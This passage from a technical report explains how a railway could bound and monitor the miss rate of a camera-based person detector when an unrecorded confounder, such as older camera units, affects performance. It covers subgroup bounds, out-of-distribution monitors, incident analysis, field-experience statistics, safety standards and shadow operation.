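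But video frames are rarely independent. If the 1,000 images came from 20 staged sessions, frames from the same session would share an actor, a place and probably a camera. The true uncertainty could then be much larger, and the engineers should calculate it from the differences between sessions.

Measuring a small group directly is also difficult. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports imprecise estimates for patient groups with few members or few events. It also reports that no training method it tested consistently improved on ordinary training for the worst-off group. The railway therefore cannot assume that a special training method will remove the problem.

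### When the condition is missing from the test

If no person image came from an old unit, the share a is zero and the bound allows a miss rate of 100%. More images from new units would not lower the bound, even if the detector missed nobody in them. The railway can then limit the harm only by limiting how often the untested condition occurs in service.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues use this approach for inputs outside a system's specified conditions in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). They assume that the system fails on every such input, and add the probability of meeting one to the failure rate from the test. If old units filmed 5% of people in service but none in the test, the railway's overall limit would be 0.95 × 2% + 5%, or 6.9%. Fleet records might support the 5% for equipment, but for a condition that nobody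 has named, the figure would have to come from expert judgement, which Kläs and colleagues say should be suitably pessimistic.

### Why results for recorded situations are not enough

A natural alternative is to report the miss rate separately for each known situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain by recorded conditions such as weather and lighting, and update an estimate for each combination as evidence arrives. They tested the method on a detector of road users and the BDD100K collection of driving images:

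| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The poor result in fog doesn't show in the overall figure. The fog estimate is based on only 22 people and includes a starting assumption equivalent to one extra hit and one extra miss. When Herd and colleagues changed that assumption, the fog estimate ranged from 21.7% to 28.3%. The estimate for clear days, based on 4,242 people, hardly moved.

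The method treats the failure rate within each situation as constant. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that the combined estimate leaves out situations nobody has encountered or thought of.

On the railway, the miss rate could be 2% in every recorded combination of weather, time and place, with old units taking 10% of the person images in each. All the misses could still come from old units, which would then have a miss rate of 20%. The averages would not show this, and more data would only make the engineers more certain of each average. They could apply the subgroup bound within each situation, but the smaller samples would make the limits looser.

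Dividing the situations further helps only if somebody knows which division to make. It also leaves less data for each situation. In Herd and colleagues' test data, for example, a truck appeared on a foggy night only once, and the detector missed it.

The subgroup bound is useful only when the overall result is strong. It would have been little use for their detector, which missed 35% of people overall, because the bound is then 100% for any group that makes up less than 35% of the people in the test.

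### Which number can go into the safety case

Only the subgroup bound can directly support a numerical limit on harm without assuming how strong the confounder is. The railway could claim, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses at most 29% of people in any condition that covers at least 10% of the encounters the test represents. It would have to assume that the 1,000 images are an independent random sample of those encounters and that the detector performs the same way under that condition in service.

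Such a claim can be hard to improve. Lowering the limit from 29% to 15% for a condition with a 10% share would require the detector to miss at most 8 of the 1,000 people. To reach the same 15% limit for a condition with a 1% share, the detector would have to find everyone in about 2,000 independent images.

The sensitivity table can show what would have to be true for the claim to fail, but any number taken from it depends on R₁ and R₂. The calibration curve depends on the model used to draw it and on a utility that nobody can measure for an unrecorded variable. Both could help justify a residual doubt if the safety case labels their results as scenarios rather than limits.

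Kläs and colleagues show how to combine a test result with known weaknesses in the data. For a target failure rate of 0.2% and a confidence of 99.99%, they allow fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images. If up to 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, they allow fewer than 64. They leave biased data to future work, so their calculation has no term for a confounder. The railway could multiply the upper limit on its test miss rate by the largest plausible R₁. This is another form of the subgroup bound. If the railway can show that no condition will be more than three times as common in service as in the test, its limit rises from 2.9% to 8.7%. It would need to control its cameras, routes and operating conditions to justify the factor of three.

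## What monitoring in operation can reveal

Controlling cameras and routes limits harm only from conditions the railway knows how to control. To support the detection claim, that it would notice any remaining confounder in time, the railway has to watch the detector at work. It can monitor the images going in, the outcomes or the incidents:

| Monitoring | What goes in | What triggers action | How the camera confounder would show |
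|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Each new image, or the features a network computes from it | The image is too unlike the training data | People filmed by old units look unfamiliar |
| Outcome monitor | The detector's outputs and a later record of who was on the track | The miss rate exceeds a set limit | Misses rise on trains with old units |
| Incident analysis | Accidents, near misses and the records around them | One serious event, or a cause that recurs | The trains involved turn out to carry old units |

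Only the input monitor can act before a miss, since the other two need at least one failure to work with.

### Why a broken association can look familiar

An input monitor gives every image a familiarity score. Some monitors base it on the model's confidence in its answer, and others on how far the image's internal features are from those of the training images. Developers usually set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of ordinary images.

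On the railway, people and old camera units are both familiar from the training data, and only the combination is rare.

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, varying how often the background matched the bird, and then showed them landscapes without birds. The monitor accepted 60% of these landscapes as familiar when background and bird were unrelated in training, and 74% when they matched 90% of the time. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the monitor accepted most of the landscapes at every setting. The networks classified 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds.

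Ming and colleagues also compared five scoring methods on networks trained with a 70% match. The methods accepted between 58% and 77% of the empty landscapes. The best method accepted fewer than 1% of images unrelated to birds or landscapes, so a monitor can do very well on a conventional test and still miss inputs that share a shortcut with the training data.

They explain the failure with a simplified model that has two classes. For an input that contains the shortcut cue but no real evidence, the model's confidence in the first class is

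P = σ(2βs + log(η/(1 − η)))

Here s is the strength of the cue, β is a positive constant, η is the share of the first class, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula does not depend on real evidence. If the classes are equally common and 2βs is 3, the model's confidence is 95%, and it approaches 100% as the cue gets stronger.

Newer monitors solve some of these tests but not others. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared 12 methods on five image collections. The table shows the best result for each, where a monitor that guessed at random would accept 95%:

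| Training task | Unfamiliar images | Share accepted by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | Landscapes without birds | 4.7% |
| City cars and country cars | Typical surroundings without a car | 19.0% |
| 100 everyday classes | Cues such as a bird feeder, without the object | 52.6% |
| 24 kinds of animal | Other animals on the same backgrounds | 70.1% |
| Hair colour | Bald men | 93.7% |

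The bird test is nearly solved, but the result for bald men is hardly better than guessing. Zohrabi and colleagues also found that training the underlying network further on the bird pictures generally made the monitors worse. The railway's monitor might therefore work better if it is based on a general-purpose network rather than on the detector.

All these tests pair an unfamiliar object with a familiar cue, like a deer filmed by a new camera unit. The person that the railway's detector misses is a familiar kind of object in a rare pairing, and the benchmarks class rare pairings as familiar. Zohrabi and colleagues designed their own method, which performed best in four of the five tests, to accept such pairings. It finds training images that lie closer to the average of another class and computes a separate average for them. On the railway, the 500 images of people from old units might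 form such a group, and the monitor would then treat the dangerous combination as normal.

### When the input contains something new

Input monitors can also miss a feature that never appeared in training. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on skin images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then tested 40 monitoring methods on images with ink marks or colour charts. Medical metadata would not identify these images, so a monitor has to detect them from the pixels.

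Most methods did better when the mark resembled the red-brown lesions that the network had learned to examine. With one widely used method, the AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The network's accuracy fell on images with the poorly detected colours, by 20 percentage points for purple ink and by 9 points for black. Anthony and colleagues reported each method at its best setting, which a developer could not choose without knowing the mark in advance.

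They traced part of the effect to how these methods measure distance. Many of the methods give less weight to features that vary widely among the training images, and differences in ink colour showed up mostly in such features. The same could happen with the train camera. The project used two types of unit, so sharpening varies throughout its training data, and a monitor of this kind may learn to give it less weight.

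A model can be right about an unfamiliar image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common methods measure uncertainty or distance, which is different from measuring whether an image is outside the training distribution. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that foreign marks in medical images can raise a model's confidence, partly because of correlations in the training data. Methods based on internal features detected such images better than methods based on confidence, but were usually worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. The paper recommends using both. Even a change in one known attribute is hard to monitor reliably. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, found that existing methods performed inconsistently when only the age of the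 subjects or the brightness of the images changed.

Some recent methods examine combinations of objects or their parts. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses information about which objects normally appear together, and *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) checks both the parts of an object and how they fit together. These methods suit a confounder that is itself an object, such as a warning jacket. They seem less suited to sharpening, which is neither an object nor a part of one.

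Another kind of input monitor checks named conditions instead of how familiar the input is. In Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's parking system, sensors measure conditions such as light, fog and rain, and a Bayesian network uses the measurements to calculate the expected performance and its uncertainty. The conditions come from their hazard analysis and fault tree, so an unrecorded confounder missing from both would not affect either value.

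Choosing a trigger is also difficult in practice. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries. Five reported trouble defining the measurements and limits for a monitor. Another problem was that a vehicle's computer may have too little capacity to run the monitor alongside everything else.

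### Comparing outputs with what was really there

An outcome monitor counts errors instead of checking whether inputs are familiar. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test, in which developers compare labelled data from before and after release and act if the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Since standard tests cannot directly check whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the paper suggests first testing whether the frequency of each label has changed. If it has not, developers can compare inputs and labels jointly or compare the inputs separately for each label.

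An overall error rate can hide the camera confounder. If old units film 10% of the people in service, as they did in the test, the overall miss rate can stay at 2% while trains with old units miss 20%, and the monitor will not raise an alarm. The railway should therefore also calculate the rate for each train. It can do this without suspecting the cameras, because each train's rate reflects all the equipment fitted to that train.

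It is harder to find out who was on the track. If staff review only the detector's alarms, they will find false alarms but never a missed person. If they review random frames and one frame in 100,000 shows a person, they will probably find nobody in 10,000 frames. They could instead review the frames in which the driver braked or a lidar registered an upright object, but this sample leaves out people whom both the driver and the lidar missed.

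When true labels are unavailable, developers sometimes use surrogate labels from rules of thumb or other models. These are useful only if their source does not share the detector's weakness. A second model trained on the same staged images may rely on the same sharpening signature, and the two would then agree about almost every frame and miss the same people.

Harm can accumulate before the ground truth is known. Suppose trains with old units meet 50 people a month, and the railway needs three months to review its recordings. At a miss rate of 20%, the detector will have missed about 30 people before the first results arrive. In medicine, the delay may depend on how long a disease takes to show.

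Estimating accuracy without labels requires assumptions about what has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can do it for every kind of change, because the same new inputs can be compatible with two different error rates, depending on how the data shifted. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tests an extreme case, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs stay the same. None of its label-free indicators changed at all. Labels are easier to obtain for the railway than for a lender, because a person looking at a frame can usually tell whether somebody is on the track.

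### What incidents reveal about causes not yet seen

Incident analysis is the only form of monitoring in which people routinely look for facts outside the data. After a near miss, an investigator can inspect the train, read the workshop's log and find that the train has an old camera unit, even if no database records this.

The investigator also needs to know how common old units are. If they make up 90% of the fleet, five near misses that all involve old units are unremarkable. If they make up 10% and all trains meet people equally often, the probability that all five involve old units by chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

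Past failures can also indicate how many causes remain undiscovered. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

probability that the next failure has an unseen cause ≈ (causes seen exactly once) / (failures analysed)

Suppose the railway has analysed 200 failures and 12 causes have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will have a new cause is 12/200, or 6%. This works because if we set aside each failure in turn and look for its cause among the other 199, 12 of the 200 have no match, so those 12 would have looked new.

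The estimate is rough. If another 10 causes had appeared exactly twice, an approximate 95% interval would run from 0.5% to 11.5%. It also depends on these assumptions:

- Failures occur independently, and the mix of causes stays the same.
- The railway learns of failures regardless of their cause.
- Analysts identify each cause correctly and use consistent categories.

The last assumption is especially doubtful for a confounder. If investigators attribute misses on old units to "poor light" or "dark clothing", the camera never appears as a cause, and the estimate falls as more failures are assigned to familiar categories. More detailed categories would raise the estimate, because more causes would appear only once. The 6% is also a share of failures, so it does not measure how often they happen. It might justify continuing the investigation, but it does not set an upper limit on the harm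 from an unseen cause.

### What a period without failures proves

Suppose the detector meets n people in service and misses none. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p for which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the railway needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss (the rule of three). If a train meets a person once every 10,000 kilometres, that takes about 30 million kilometres of running.

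The rule holds only if somebody notices every miss. If the railway learns of only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The encounters must also be independent, so 3,000 frames of one person walking along the track count as one encounter.

Future service must also resemble the service already observed. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates reliability using the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. The failure rate can change if the profile changes, even when the model stays the same.

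Conservative Bayesian inference combines operating experience with the evidence engineers usually have about a system before it enters service. It does not require them to supply a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. They state only what they can justify, for example 90% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The method then finds the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to neural networks.

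For a target miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the worst case puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the target. After 3,000 encounters without a miss, confidence that the detector meets the target rises from 90% to 99.3%. If the engineers began with only 50% confidence in the lower rate, it would rise to 93.7%.

"Conservative" refers to the choice of distribution. The published theorems still assume independent trials and a constant operational profile, and Zhao and colleagues call changes to the profile a major challenge for any argument based on field use.

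### A pilot that misses the camera confounder

Suppose the railway runs a pilot only on trains with new units. If the detector misses people only with old units, the pilot records no misses, however long it lasts. After 3,000 encounters, the railway claims with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000. When old units join the fleet, the detector misses 20% of the people they film, which is 200 times the claimed limit.

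The arithmetic was correct, but the pilot varied the camera unit little more than the staged sessions had. Fourteen encounters with old units would have had a 96% chance of at least one miss.

A pilot must therefore vary the conditions that data collection held fixed. The engineers can start with the known conditions of the staged sessions, such as the crew, equipment, speed and season, and include alternatives to each in the pilot. Choosing trains at random from the entire fleet is the best protection against conditions that nobody has identified. If 10% of the fleet carries old units, a random sample of 20 trains has a 12% chance of including none, and a sample of 30 has a 4% chance. The railway should also keep the serial numbers and maintenance records of every train in the pilot, so that investigators can compare them after a miss.

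Random selection covers only variation that exists during the pilot, so it could not include a camera that the railway buys two years later.

### Standards and duties after release

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, connects monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a quantity measured in operation, with a threshold attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developers must revise the argument or change the system. A poor result on an ordinary performance measure, such as average accuracy, does not necessarily make a claim false.

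For the train camera, indicators could include:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 15% of people on any train. | Share of people registered by the lidar that the detector missed, for each train | 15%, with an allowance for chance |
| Every train carries a camera unit that the railway has tested. | Number of trains with an untested unit | One train |
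| Staff learn of misses within a week. | Time from encounter to completed review | Seven days |

The indicator for untested units can warn the railway before the system fails to detect anybody, because it monitors an assumption instead of an error rate. However, it works only if somebody has already recognised that the camera unit matters. Monitoring the miss rate for each train does not require that knowledge, but it can reveal a problem only after misses have occurred.

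ISO 21448 describes how a hidden weakness leads to harm. As Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a triggering condition activates the weakness, called a functional insufficiency, which produces a wrong output and may then cause hazardous behaviour. Zeller's fault trees also pair a weakness with a trigger.

According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard requires developers to keep monitoring the system after release, to check their estimate of the risk from unknown scenarios and to identify new risks as the surroundings change. Sensors can change too, for example as they age.

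An estimate of unknown risk may need an expiry date. In Kläs and colleagues' stop-sign example, the probability that the system meets conditions outside its specification grows as sign designs and streets change. When that probability reaches 0.05%, the allowable failure rate in testing drops from 0.2% to about 0.15%. A railway could likewise set a date by which it must renew its estimate, even if monitoring has found nothing.

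Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 will require them to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or 10 days if someone has died. These duties will not apply to products exempted under EU rail legislation. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to carry out surveillance and report serious incidents.

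In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. For devices that use AI, the FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 also recommended plans for monitoring performance after release, but such guidance is not binding.

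Harm gets reported only if someone connects it with the model. If a model overlooks a collapsed lung because the patient has no chest drain, the doctor may see only a late diagnosis and have no reason to report the model. Active monitoring can find such cases if it compares the model's outputs with later diagnoses for all patients.

### Finding the confounder before it does harm

A critic can object that outcome monitoring and incident analysis reveal a confounder through the harm it causes, so relying on them in a safety case would make test subjects of passengers and the public. Quick detection is a poor defence for a system whose first error can kill someone.

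Shadow operation answers much of this objection. The detector runs on trains with drivers and records its outputs, but it cannot control the brakes. Staff compare the outputs with what the driver saw and the lidar detected, so they can find people the detector missed without the miss causing an accident. At one encounter every 10,000 kilometres, the 14 encounters needed to expose the camera confounder would take about 140,000 kilometres on trains with old units. Actors could stage these encounters much sooner, provided that the trains come from the ordinary fleet and the actors do not all wear warning jackets. Shadow operation is better at finding large faults than at ruling out small ones, because proving a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would still take about 3,000 encounters.

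A staged release limits the harm from problems that shadow operation did not reveal. The railway could begin at low speed on a few fenced lines with a driver on board, then relax one restriction at a time. Zhao and colleagues describe the same practice of relaxing restrictions as confidence grows. If the railway stops at the first miss it notices, and it notices half of all misses, it should expect two misses on average before it stops, and the restrictions have to make both survivable. A stage that adds a depot or a camera type needs its own count.

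An independent sensor can prevent an accident even when the detector fails. If the camera misses 20% of people and a lidar independently detects 90% of those, the combined system misses 2%. The weak point is the assumption that the sensors fail independently, since Zhao and colleagues warn that a difficult situation is likely to defeat both channels of a redundant system. Heavy fog might do so. Independence is fairly plausible for the sharpening signature, because a lidar does not use the camera's image. For a confounder that nobody has identified, the railway cannot know whether it affects one sensor or both.

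A second sensor also has drawbacks. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees said that requiring a second opinion lowers the share of real objects the system reports. That happens when both channels have to agree. The railway can avoid it by braking when either channel detects a person, though this causes more false alarms. Another interviewee objected that such designs move responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on both.

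Even with these measures, the objection holds in one case. If a condition first occurs after the railway has lifted its restrictions, and it defeats both the camera and the lidar, the first evidence may be an accident. The railway can make that less likely by treating every change of equipment, route or maintenance practice as a new stage and running the detector in shadow operation for a period before it controls the brakes again.
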